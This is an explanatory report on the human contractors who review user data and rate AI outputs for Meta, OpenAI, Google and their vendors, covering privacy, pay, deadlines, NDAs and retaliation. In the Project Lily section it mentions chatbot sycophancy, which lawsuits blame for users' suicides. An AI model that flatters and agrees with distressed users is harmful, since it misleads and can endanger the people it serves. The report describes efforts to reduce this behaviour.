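When the investigation came out, Meta said that it sometimes uses contractors to review what people share with Meta AI, "as stated in our privacy policy", and that it filters the data first. Its terms do allow "automated or manual" review of a user's interactions with the AI, including the content of conversations. Meta's advertising gave a different impression, with the slogan "designed for privacy, controlled by you".

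Meta and the workers agree that contractors look at some recordings, and that the recordings go through a filter first. They disagree about how well the filter works. Meta's critics also say that a sentence in the terms of service was not a fair warning.

Regulators in two countries responded within weeks. In early March, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, wrote to Meta to ask how it handles data from the glasses, and called the Swedish report "concerning".

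In Kenya, the Oversight Lab, led by the human rights lawyer Mercy Mutemi, petitioned the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner on 6 March. The group relied on Sections 8 and 9 of the country's Data Protection Act, according to BAKE's *The Oversight Lab has Lodged a Request to The ODPC*. It asked about wearers who film people without consent and, separately, about Meta's use of Kenyan workers and data to train its AI. More than 150 organisations and individuals later backed the request.

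The commissioner replied that an investigation had already begun and promised to publish the findings. The Standard's *Data Protection Commission launches probe into Ray-Ban Meta glasses* dates the reply to 31 March, while News Central's *Kenya Probes Meta Smart Glasses Over Data Use* reports that the Oversight Lab received it on 11 March. The later date may be when the group made it public. Either way, the Kenyan regulator was investigating before Meta's contract with Sama became news. A regulator can demand information the reporters could not get, such as the filter's error rate and a sample of what passed through it.

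On 4 March, Gina Bartone and Mateo Canu filed a class action against Meta and the glasses maker Luxottica of America in a federal court in California. They allege false advertising and other violations of federal and state law, saying Meta sold the glasses as private and failed to disclose that it sent recordings to a subcontractor in Kenya. Their complaint cites the Swedish report, so it isn't independent evidence of what the workers saw.

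Brian Hall, a privacy lawyer whom Gioino interviewed, thought Meta's legal liability was unclear because nothing in its privacy policy explicitly rules out human review. He worried more about bystanders, whom American privacy law does little to protect. *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs amended their complaint on 31 August to include people who never bought or wore the glasses. This strengthens one part of the case, since Meta can argue that a wearer accepted its terms but can hardly argue that a stranger on the street did. The amended complaint also covers bystanders who notice the glasses and agree to be filmed, on the grounds that they haven't agreed to let people overseas review the footage.

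Meta said it disagrees with the allegations and will fight them. In September, the case was still in litigation and the claims were unproven. Meta was still describing its review practice in much the same terms as in February, and had not announced anything comparable to the new choice Apple gave Siri users in 2019. Meta's customers don't seem to have minded much. Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026) reported in August that sales were still growing, although some schools, courts and restaurants had begun to ban the glasses.

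### The end of Sama's contract

On 16 April 2026, less than seven weeks after the investigation appeared, Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people at its Nairobi office, where Meta had ended a "major engagement". Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama tried to keep the work. The employees got six days' notice, according to The Next Web.

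The number of layoffs does not show how many people reviewed footage from the glasses. TechMoran's *Sama to Lay Off Over 1,100 Workers in Nairobi* quotes a statement in which Sama said only that "a significant number" of the 1,108 were on the workstream that Meta had ended, and Sama did several kinds of work for Meta.

People close to the events have given conflicting reasons for Meta's decision:

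- Meta said that Sama "don't meet our standards", but declined to name the standards or say when it had assessed them.
- Sama said it was "surprised and disappointed" and that nobody had told it of any failure. Its country lead, Annepeace Alwala, said that shifts in client programmes are common in the industry, as Citizen Digital's *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees* reported.
- Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, accused Meta of retaliating against the workers who had spoken out, and said that it was enforcing "standards of secrecy". Meta did not respond to this accusation.
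- HapaKenya (2026) mentioned speculation that Meta was retreating from Kenya because of the data protection inquiry.

If the standard that Sama failed to meet was confidentiality, Meta and Wambalo are giving the same reason in different words. Meta could also have dropped Sama to end the bad publicity, without meaning to punish anyone. The timing makes it likely that the investigation contributed to the decision, but it fits all of these motives equally well. Evidence that Meta had complained about Sama's work before 27 February would considerably strengthen Meta's case, but the company hasn't produced any.

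The Swedish reporters interviewed 32 people, so at least 97% of the workers who faced redundancy had not spoken to them. Even if Wambalo is right about Meta's motive, The Next Web's conclusion that the workers lost their jobs for talking applies to few of them.

Losing a job at Sama may be a large financial loss. In *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, Vota (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 1,115 young people who had applied for Sama's training. Those who got training and a job referral to Sama earned 37% more per month than the comparison group, while those who got only the training gained nothing. People who later left Sama still reported higher earnings, but they had left one at a time and often by choice. Vota points out that nobody has studied what happens when 1,108 people with the same skills look for work in Nairobi in the same month.

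On 9 November, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama was winding down its operations and selling its assets, according to a letter to creditors that TIME had reviewed.

These lawsuits are presumably the Kenyan ones over content moderation, since the class action over the glasses names Meta and Luxottica. Sama and Meta had been in court in Kenya since 2022. AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026) describes a case in which some 200 former Facebook moderators are seeking $1.6 billion over low pay, long hours and poor mental health support. A judge was due to rule on petitions in two of the moderators' cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed the rulings, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

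Lawsuits are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Sama had worked for Meta since 2017 and once had about 1,500 people labelling its data. Losing a client that size leaves a firm with much less money for lawyers, so the end of the contract probably made the lawsuits harder to survive. But the moderators' claims were years older than the glasses investigation, so it would be a stretch to say that the investigation destroyed Sama.

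Sama's liquidation doesn't end the moderators' claims against Meta. But people with unproven claims against a bankrupt firm usually have to wait alongside its other creditors, and the moderators may recover little from Sama even if they win. The liquidation may also complicate the inquiries into the glasses, since anyone who wants Sama's records of what Meta sent to Nairobi may now have to get them from a liquidator.

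### Project Lily

In September 2026, the technology site 404 Media published *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), which reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies. The evidence is stronger than in the glasses case because Cox saw the material itself, including instruction guides, Slack channels, the rating system and several real prompts.

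A reviewer chooses a task from a dashboard, which then displays a user's prompt and sometimes the entire conversation. The reviewer reads it, summarizes what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of replies from ChatGPT. The summary makes sense as a separate step because, according to the guide, replies should "understand the user's intent", and a reviewer who has misread the request will misjudge the replies.

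Reviewers sometimes see a "user memories summary" above the prompt. ChatGPT can keep notes on what a person has told it so that it can tailor later answers, and the summary gives an overview of what the person has used the chatbot for and, in some cases, where they may live. OpenAI presumably shows it to reviewers because a good reply can depend on the notes. For example, a chicken recipe is a bad answer for someone who has told ChatGPT they are vegetarian. But a reviewer who opens one question about a rash may also learn about the same person's job, town and divorce.

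The dashboard does not show usernames. OpenAI told Cox that it also runs conversations through a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information, before contractors see them. On its website, OpenAI acknowledges that the filter "can miss uncommon identifiers or ambiguous private references" and makes more mistakes when it has little context. Software can recognise a phone number more easily than it can detect that "the only vet in our village" identifies someone, especially if the village appears in the memories summary and the vet in the prompt.

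Small error rates still matter at this scale. Suppose that contractors read 100,000 conversations, that one in ten contains an identifying detail, and that the filter removes 98% of those details. Reviewers would see about 200 of them. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be much better or worse. Under the guide, reviewers are supposed to escalate any task with personal information, which may stop the next contractor from seeing it, but only after the first one has read it.

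Cox asked someone who works with the prompts whether users know that humans read their chats, and the worker said "No." One worker can't know what more than 900 million users believe, so the prompts are better evidence. In some of them, users asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote.

ChatGPT's settings have long included a switch called "Improve the model for everyone", which controls whether OpenAI may use a person's chats for training. A user who reads that label could easily imagine software processing the chats rather than a contractor rating them. The label is accurate, but like Meta's terms, it omits the human review, which users would probably care about most.

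OpenAI has a reasonable case for reading some real conversations. The instructions that Cox saw were partly meant to make ChatGPT less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter and agree with users) and to stop it from presenting itself as human-like. Several lawsuits blame an overly sycophantic model for users' suicides. Test prompts invented by staff are a poor substitute for real conversations, because sycophancy often builds up over a long conversation with someone who is upset. But this doesn't explain why OpenAI couldn't ask users for permission more plainly, as Apple did.

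Project Lily is separate from the safety reviews OpenAI had already announced, in which people read chats after the company detects a user planning to hurt others. Most users will never trigger such a review, but an ordinary question can end up in Project Lily.

Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models, which suggests the practice isn't limited to OpenAI and Meta. The confirmation doesn't establish that Anthropic's reviewers see whole conversations or anything like a memories summary, and no worker has yet reported whether they do.

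### The robot vacuum images

Cox did not quote any of the prompts, to protect sources, and the Swedish reporters never had the footage from the glasses. Readers therefore have to take more on trust, but neither investigation exposed the users any further.

In December 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that data workers in Venezuela had posted private pictures from robot vacuum cleaners in closed social media groups. The pictures came from test versions of the Roomba, and its manufacturer, iRobot, had sent them to Scale AI for labelling. One picture showed a woman on the toilet, and another showed a child's face. iRobot said that the people in the test homes had agreed to the recording.

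Remote workers discuss their tasks in online groups, where a strange image is an obvious thing to share. The labellers were not trying to expose iRobot, though their motives made little difference to the woman in the picture. She may have agreed to let a company train its software on images of her home, but that is very different from agreeing to let strangers share them, and nobody can reliably take back a screenshot once it is in a group chat.

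The leaked iRobot images proved that labellers had received recognisable pictures of people in their bathrooms, which interviews alone could not have done. A worker can often prove nearly as much with less harm to the user's privacy, for instance by sharing the guidelines for handling nudity or a screenshot that hides the user's content. Even that would have been difficult at Sama, which did not allow recording devices in the work area. The rule protected wearers from a leak like iRobot's, but it also left the Swedish reporters with no footage or documents from the work floor to check the interviews against.

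## What workers revealed about pay, speed and data quality

Raters' pay and deadlines also matter to a chatbot's users, because they can affect the accuracy of its training data. A rater who gets five minutes to check an answer that needs fifteen has to guess at some of it. Raters who don't know how the vendor scores them may write what they think reviewers want to see, and a rater who could lose the work at any time has little reason to admit that they can't do a task.

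The harm these errors do depends on whether they are random. Suppose a fifth of raters are so rushed that they pick between the two answers at random. The client can still detect a slight preference with the same confidence, but has to buy about 56% more ratings.

If hurried raters all take the same shortcut, such as favouring the answer that sounds more confident, collecting more ratings doesn't fix the mistake, even when several raters judge the same case.

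Workers have disclosed a lot about their wages and deadlines. Few could measure the accuracy of the data, because that requires a set of correct answers for comparison. Claims about how working conditions affect the models are therefore mostly inferences, though some experiments provide relevant evidence.

### Sama's work for OpenAI

The case with the best documents on pay, and one of the oldest, is Sama's labelling of text for OpenAI, which began in November 2021. For *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) read hundreds of pages of internal documents from both companies, including payslips, and interviewed four of the roughly three dozen workers on the project, who all spoke anonymously.

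OpenAI wanted the labels for a program that detects toxic text. It sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, some of which described child sexual abuse, murder or torture in graphic detail. Three teams labelled them, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI confirmed that the program became part of ChatGPT and that the work also helped remove toxic material from training data.

Under the contracts, OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, and the senior labellers who checked their work could make up to $2. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52. Sama said that workers could earn $1.46 to $3.74 after tax, but declined to say which jobs paid near the top of that range. It said the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits and team leaders.

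The companies and the workers also disagreed about the workload, which matters more for data quality. Three employees said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the number was 70, and OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. A labeller has about two minutes per passage at 250 a shift, which is too little to read 1,000 words carefully, and nearly eight minutes at 70, which is enough.

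Some cases would have stayed unclear even with more time. In March 2022, a labeller asked OpenAI how to classify a story in which the victim of a rape later seems to consent. The document contains no reply. If none came, the labeller had to guess, and colleagues with similar passages may have guessed differently.

All four interviewees said the work had scarred them mentally, and that counselling was rare because of the pressure to be productive. Sama replied that workers could see licensed therapists at any time, alone or in groups. OpenAI said that pay and mental health care were Sama's responsibility, and that it had understood workers could opt out without penalty.

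Sama cancelled the contracts eight months early. It blamed a separate pilot project in which it had collected 1,400 images for OpenAI, saying that OpenAI had added illegal categories after the work began. A billing document lists some of the images under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. The four employees said managers had told them the reason was TIME's exposé of Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Three days after that story came out, Sama's chief executive told senior staff that the OpenAI work would end, so the publicity may well have contributed.

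The payslips and contracts are strong evidence about pay. But Perrigo reported no error rate for the labels, so it is unknown whether the pace made ChatGPT's filter worse.

### Pay tiers and deadlines at GlobalLogic

GlobalLogic's raters in the United States earn far more than Sama's labellers did, and their complaint was partly about unequal pay for the same job. In 2025, its generalist raters and "super raters", about 1,800 people by their own count, addressed Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter* to executives at GlobalLogic and Google. They attached the results of their own survey. Generalist raters who had never been promoted earned an average of $17.47 an hour. Super raters earned an average of $21.85, with a range of $20 to $30 for the same role. About 70% said their promotion had come without a raise.

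The raters did not publish the number of responses, but if the same people answered all three questions about paid leave, the smallest sample that fits the published percentages is 126, or 7% of the workforce. Fortune (2025) reported that a task lead named Levario had circulated a union survey on pay and conditions early that year, probably the same survey. People who answer a union's pay survey are likely to be less satisfied than their colleagues. That would skew the results on opinions more than those on hourly wages, which respondents can read off a payslip.

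According to the letter, raters were turning down jobs as editors and reviewers because the extra responsibility brought no extra pay. If so, low pay could directly affect quality, because reviewers catch other raters' mistakes. The letter doesn't give the number of refusals.

Communications Workers of America, the parent union, collected the accounts of deadlines by interviewing people whom staffing firms had placed on GlobalLogic's Google projects. One worker checked facts all day under close monitoring, with five minutes for each task. Another recalled a manager warning, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job".

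People who rate Google's products had faced this kind of time pressure before. In a 2024 Fortune essay, a Google Search rater in Oklahoma described having a few minutes to label each result, "less time than it takes to do the job right".

### The survey of US data workers

These interviews were part of a larger study that the union ran with TechEquity between April and July 2025. The two organisations surveyed 160 people at 28 vendors and interviewed 15 of them. The union tested the questionnaire on its own members, then shared it on social media and through worker networks. Because respondents chose to answer a union's survey, the percentages may not hold for American data workers in general.

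Most respondents (69%) had to meet an "average estimated time" for their tasks, and more than half of these said it was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% had skipped or escalated tasks for lack of time, and 33% did so frequently every week. Skipping can protect quality, as Google recognised in its old rule for Gemini raters. But if everyone skips the long answers, the client gets few ratings of them unless the vendor finds someone with more time.

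Some vendors also set time limits that can leave work unpaid. A worker at Telus might get five minutes to check a three-hour YouTube video, with no pay for extra time. A former Outlier worker had two hours to get a model to "break", and received no pay if it didn't. This rule encourages workers to find real weaknesses quickly, but also to submit doubtful ones just before time runs out, which would make the model look less safe than it is.

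Only 14% of respondents thought the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear, and 31% had been suspended, usually without pay. The study's summary reports that 87% "regularly" get tasks for which they lack adequate training, but this figure seems to include everyone who did not answer "never". In the breakdown, 83% reported the problem at least monthly: 20% several times a day, 26% several times a week and 37% at least once a month. The 46% who had it at least several times a week are a better measure of a regular problem.

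The union concludes that workers' lack of control leads to "higher-risk AI systems". That is plausible, but the study did not measure how accurate anyone's ratings were. Vendors presumably have that data. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy using guidelines that did not cover many of the answers, and Telus scores its workers every week on quality control tasks. Those scores, broken down by time limit, would be much better evidence than workers' impressions.

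### Unpaid time at Outlier

AlgorithmWatch's reporters investigated Outlier by contacting more than 200 data workers on four continents and holding in-depth interviews with over 50 contractors for Outlier and its competitors. The reporters did not count how many interviewees reported each problem, so the interviews show that a practice exists in several countries but not how common it is.

John, a British contractor, did 36 hours of paid work at $15 an hour and 12 hours of unpaid training over three months, which comes to $11.25 for each hour he worked. Others estimated that they made about $4 an hour in Portugal, under $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany once they included unpaid time. These are rough estimates from individuals. Outlier replied to the reporters but did not answer their specific questions.

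Contractors who ran out of time on a task could give it up or continue at a lower rate, and on some projects they earned nothing if they missed a second deadline. An American teacher with a PhD spent two hours reworking a document in which the software had flagged two problems. The teacher fixed one, couldn't find the other, and faced no pay for the task. Such a rule gives workers a reason to submit whatever the software will accept, whether or not it improves the document.

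Workers with little other income can't easily resist these incentives. The people surveyed for *Data Work in Egypt* earned about $59 a month from platforms for an average of 12.3 hours of work a week, which comes to roughly $1.10 an hour. Three quarters depended on that money to pay their bills.

### Experiments on pay and time

Researchers have tested some of these effects on crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for pay. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in some. They paid participants £1.95 and offered a random half of them another £0.75 for finishing in the most accurate 10%.

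The bonus made no meaningful difference to accuracy. Beck and colleagues suggest that people were already doing their best, or that the bonus was too small or seemed out of reach. Accuracy depended far more on the type of error. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for emissions data. This supports the raters' complaints about missing expertise better than their complaints about pay. However, a small bonus is very different from a wage that covers the rent, and no participant risked losing their pay when a timer ran out.

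The same experiment gave mixed results on speed and accuracy. People who took longer were no more accurate in a simple comparison, but they were more accurate after the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes to AI and other factors. Neither result shows how a deadline affects accuracy, because participants chose their own pace.

Other studies did put people under time pressure. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), time pressure slightly reduced accuracy and made participants rely more on an AI's advice. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with enough time were better at judging whether sources were relevant and trustworthy. Neither task was data work, but both resemble what a rater does when checking an answer. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of research on annotation, concludes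 that strict viewing limits reduce performance and that long sessions without breaks make people's answers less consistent.

Projects that happened to pay people differently are harder to learn from. For *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025), a company paid its own annotators by the hour and external ones per accepted conversation. The researchers thought the difference in pay might have affected quality. But the internal annotators also worked at the company that designed the task, so any difference between the groups could have come from that.

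The raters are probably right that tight deadlines make their work worse, but these experiments don't show how much worse. A vendor could measure this fairly cheaply by randomly varying the time limit and comparing scores on its quality control tasks.

### Contractors who let AI do the work

Contractors under time pressure can also use a chatbot to do the task. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published in September, draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two of them said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

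There is no count of the dismissals. One contractor said "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Mercor, which had hired two of Cox's sources, said its contracts forbid using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

Other contractors do most of the checking for AI-written work. They look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation such as too many dashes, and work that arrives very quickly, and they ask each other on Slack for opinions. Their instructions forbid automated AI detectors as unreliable and tell them to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". Reviewers also aren't allowed to tell a contractor why they suspect AI, since that would help people hide it. This rule is sensible, but it makes a false accusation hard to contest for someone who just writes quickly and neatly.

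Researchers who hire crowdworkers have the same problem. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-written responses, most often because of the style or speed. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed them, which suggests that newer researchers miss some cases. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

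Velutharambath and colleagues cite studies estimating that about a third of crowdworkers use AI for writing tasks. The share among OpenAI's contractors could be lower, because they risk losing better-paid jobs, or higher, because models have improved since those studies.

A client pays for human judgement because it wants something its model can't supply. If a contractor asks ChatGPT to critique ChatGPT's reply, OpenAI is paying for its own model's output. Relying on a model can change the data substantially even when a person stays involved. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment with 410 crowdworkers on subjective labelling tasks, people who saw a model's suggested labels often adopted them. They were no faster but felt more confident. When the researchers graded models against those labels, the scores for some categories rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1,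 although the models had not improved. A company that unknowingly tests its model on such data would overestimate the model's performance.

Andrew Lauzon, a super rater at GlobalLogic and a union member, said in an interview quoted by Communications Workers of America that raters who didn't know something were told to ask Gemini instead of doing their own research. Lauzon said the aim was to finish in five minutes and collect as many data points as possible. If this is accurate, raters were using Gemini to help grade Gemini, and a rule against cheating would not have prevented it because they were following instructions.

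AI use is hardest to spot when a rater only clicks on the better of two answers. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a statistical test for labels that doesn't require knowing the right answers. Roughly, it measures whether a worker's labels contain human information beyond what an AI could have supplied. The method detected low-effort cheating in real datasets, but still needs work to distinguish such cheating from productive AI use.

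Another contractor, who had trained models for several companies, told Cox about rating at random or deliberately choosing the worst answer, partly to sabotage the models. Choosing the worst answer does more damage than rating at random, because each wrong choice cancels out a careful rater's correct one. The contractor doubted that the bad ratings made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too.

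## What keeps data workers silent

Data workers often refuse researchers' requests for interviews. The labour rights group Equidem approached labellers and moderators in Colombia, Kenya, Ghana and the Philippines. In Colombia, 75 of the 105 workers it contacted declined to talk, as did 68 of 110 in Kenya, according to *How NDAs Became the AI Industry’s Tool for Surveillance and Silence* (Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee, 2025).

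Equidem asked organisers and union leaders why so many people had refused, and they blamed NDAs. They are well placed to know, because workers bring them their worries about contracts. Kanyugi, the vice-president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, described workers who arrive "shaking, terrified by what they've signed". Still, the organisers were explaining other people's refusals, and some of those people may have been too busy, or wary of strangers with questions. Equidem also couldn't isolate the effect of NDAs, because it had no comparison group of similar workers who hadn't signed one. NDAs probably explain many of the refusals, but workers have other reasons to keep quiet too.

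### What NDAs do

Workers usually sign an NDA when they start, before they know what the job will involve, and it forbids them from sharing anything it defines as confidential. A Colombian moderator quoted in Jacobin's *The Hidden Human Cost of AI Moderation* "didn't think twice at the time" about signing, but later had nightmares about the content and feared that discussing them in therapy would break the agreement. Onyango, a Kenyan labeller, told Equidem about keeping everything from close family for the same reason.

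It's possible that neither agreement forbids these conversations. But a worker who can't afford a lawyer has to guess what "confidential" covers. They could lose the job if they guess wrong, while saying nothing carries no legal risk. A vague NDA can therefore keep workers from discussing much more than the company needs to protect.

An NDA clause can keep data workers quiet even if no court would enforce it, because the vendor can end their contracts instead of suing. Suing someone who earns a few dollars an hour would cost more than ending the contract, recover very little, and put the NDA in front of a judge. The best-known retaliation disputes are all about lost jobs, and none is a vendor's lawsuit over a broken NDA.

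Some terms also affect how workers talk to each other. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) quotes a rule from the vendor Appen against joining outside groups or chats "to discuss confidential information". Read literally, the rule lets workers use such groups to complain about late payments, but a cautious worker might leave the group anyway. Reporters would then lose sources. Dias could investigate Brazilian data work only by contacting workers directly and joining the groups where they help each other with tasks.

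### When workers don't know the client

Code names keep some workers from disclosing the most newsworthy fact, whose product they work on. On the vendor Telus's platform, Dias found a project called "Spoofy Doo" that paid Egyptians $50 to record videos that looked like security camera footage. Another project paid people in six countries to photograph and film their identity documents, with Americans getting $25 and Indians $7. Neither listing named a client. A worker who found such a project suspicious could describe the task to a reporter, but the reporter wouldn't know which company to ask about it.

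Workers may also not know there is anything to object to. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in February 2026 that Appen had supplied a secret US military unit called Big Safari, and that gig workers in Africa had contributed without knowing it.

Clients rarely disclose which vendors they use. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta refused to name the annotation services behind their models, Silva reports in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, written for the Dutch research organisation SOMO. SOMO instead searched news reports, union statements and company publications, and found at least 30 vendors that work for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia. Amazon alone seems to use 18. The list is useful to reporters, but it doesn't help workers much to identify the client behind a code name, because the big vendors have several clients. Appen,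 for example, works for every company in the study except Google.

NDAs can also hide the vendor's identity. Fuentes, the Venezuelan labeller in Medellín, told AFP that a former employer had failed to pay about $900 for three months' work after a payroll software update. According to Rojas's *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, an NDA prevented Fuentes from naming the company. Other workers therefore couldn't learn from the story which platform to avoid, and the company didn't have to answer the accusation.

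### Short contracts, closed accounts and visas

A vendor can let a worker's short contract run out, or stop offering tasks to someone paid by the task, without giving a reason. This makes retaliation hard to prove, since projects often end for reasons unrelated to the worker. People who want more work also have to stay on good terms with the vendor, even when nobody has threatened them.

Kenyan courts have begun to limit the use of repeated short-term contracts in other kinds of work. On 24 July 2026, the Court of Appeal ruled against Embu County for keeping workers in permanent roles on such contracts or on casual terms, as Kamau (2026) reported in *Court of Appeal Delivers Major Win for Casual Workers*. Moderators who have worked in the same Nairobi office for years might be able to use the ruling. It would probably help platform workers less, because they would first have to establish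 that they are employees.

Platforms can also close a worker's account. In March 2024, Remotasks suddenly cut off labellers in Kenya, who say it still owed them money. Its parent company, Scale AI, told AFP that it had closed the accounts for breaches of internal rules and had paid for all completed tasks. Outsiders can't easily check either claim. A worker who loses an account may also lose access to the task history, messages and pay records that would support a complaint, unless they saved copies. Saving copies may break the NDA. Workers who don't know which rule they are supposed to have broken will also struggle to appeal.

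Moderation offices recruit abroad because they need native speakers of many languages. If a moderator's work permit depends on one employer, dismissal can mean having to leave the country, perhaps with a family and on short notice. Nobody has counted the data workers in this position. This mainly affects office workers, since most platform workers work from a country where they already live.

### Arbitration and class action waivers

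An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and it often comes with a waiver of workers' right to sue as a group. ConductAtlas' *Mandatory Arbitration and Class Action Waiver* describes both terms for users of Upwork, a general freelancing platform.

Suppose a platform owes 200 people $900 each. Hardly any lawyer would take one case for a share of $900, but many would consider a joint claim for $180,000. A waiver rules out the joint claim, so most of the 200 will probably give up. The public is also less likely to hear about a dispute that goes to arbitration, because the company's internal documents don't end up in an open court file.

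Intercept Brasil reported in 2024 that a platform used by Google made workers give up collective legal action. This is the only example of such a waiver in SOMO's article, which is mainly about the market for data work and does not compare vendors' contracts clause by clause, so it is unclear how common these waivers are in data work. They evidently don't stop every lawsuit, since workers have filed several against Scale AI in the United States.

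SOMO also looked at ratings by Fairwork, a research project that scores platforms on working conditions. Fairwork had assessed four of the 30 vendors. All four scored below 5 out of 10, and only one protected workers' freedom of association. Scale AI called Fairwork's evaluation "overly subjective in key areas".

ILAW Network's *Crowded Out of Protection* (2025) points out that many forms of crowdwork are multinational, while labour law is largely local. Someone in Medellín who works for an American platform may not know which country's courts could hear a complaint, or whether a Colombian judgment would affect the company.

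### The client's power to drop a vendor

Vendors also have reason to fear publicity, because many depend on a few large clients. SOMO found cases in which one client provided between 14% and 48% of a vendor's revenue. Clients usually have several vendors and can move work from one to another.

After Appen's American raters complained and organised, their pay rose from $10 to $14.50 an hour. About a year later, in 2024, Google announced that it was ending its contract with Appen, which accounted for roughly 30% of Appen's revenue. Appen cut $13.5 million in costs and at least 100 direct employees, and nobody knows how many contractors lost work. Google said that it wanted to be more efficient and would transfer the work to new suppliers. The order of events doesn't prove that Google was punishing the raters, and the year's delay is some evidence against it. But a rater at another vendor could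 reasonably conclude that everyone might lose their jobs if they campaigned successfully for better pay.

Clients also leave for reasons that have nothing to do with workers. When Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49% of Scale AI, Google quickly cut ties with Scale, and others followed. A month later, Scale announced it would let go of 200 employees and 500 contractors. Since contracts can end this abruptly, workers can't tell how much risk they would add by speaking. Managers can warn that bad press will drive a client away without having to prove it, and the warning became more credible when Meta dropped Sama after the smart glasses investigation.

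Amazon's cloud business screens data work vendors before recommending them to its customers. According to its promotional materials, the screening covers cybersecurity, technology controls and whether employees sign NDAs. SOMO saw no indication that it covers working conditions. Amazon replied that its supply chain standards apply to all suppliers and require them to keep workers safe and treat them with respect. Still, vendors that want Amazon's recommendation seem to have a stronger reason to collect NDAs than to improve working conditions.

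### Daniel Motaung and Sama

Motaung moved from South Africa to Nairobi in 2019 to moderate Facebook posts for Sama. In the lawsuit described in *A Win for Accountability of Big Tech in Africa*, Motaung says that Sama gave inadequate warning of the graphic content and too little psychological support, and that the dismissal was unfair and followed an attempt to unionise colleagues. According to TIME's exposé of Sama's Facebook work, the company accused Motaung in the dismissal letter of bullying and coercing colleagues and of endangering its relationship with the client. The two accounts may partly describe the same conduct, because organising a workplace requires pressing colleagues to join.

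Kenyan courts rejected Meta's argument that it should not face trial in Kenya because it hadn't employed the moderators. In 2024, the Court of Appeal allowed a related case by a larger group of moderators to continue against Meta, MyJoyOnline reported. The group says that Sama dismissed them for trying to organise a union, and that a blacklist then kept them from getting the same work at Majorel, the vendor that replaced Sama. If that is true, moderators who speak out risk losing access to the client's work at every vendor.

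Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026) describes a postponement in February, and no ruling on whether the dismissals were lawful has been reported in either case since. Motaung sued in 2022, so a worker in Nairobi who hopes a court will undo a dismissal can expect to wait years. Even so, Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports that another 30 former moderators have sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, and that one of them accuses the companies of intimidating workers and dismissing anyone who didn't comply.

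### The Appen rater who wrote to Congress

In mid-May 2023, Ed Stackhouse, who rated Google's search results and Bard for Appen, wrote to two US senators before a hearing on AI. Stackhouse warned that raters often had too little time to assess long answers, and that this could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. On 31 May, Appen dismissed Stackhouse and five other raters who had campaigned for better conditions.

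The raters said Appen and Google were punishing them for speaking publicly. In its emails, Appen gave "business conditions" as the reason. Michelle Curtis, one of the six, objected in the Alphabet Workers Union's *Workers Behind Google Search & Bard Results Illegally Fired for Speaking Out* (2023) that Appen was looking for new raters at the time and asking existing ones to work more hours.

Alphabet Workers Union's *Huge Win for Google Workers Union* (2023) reports that the six workers received a copy of an unsigned NDA minutes before they were dismissed. An unsigned agreement normally isn't binding, but people who have just lost their jobs may not want to test that.

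The union filed charges with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that enforces the right to organise. Nine days later, Appen agreed to reinstate all six with back pay. This was a settlement of sorts rather than a ruling, and NLRB's *Google LLC and Appen as Joint Employers* (2023) still listed the charge as open in July 2025. The quick reversal makes "business conditions" hard to believe, since Appen evidently still had work for the six.

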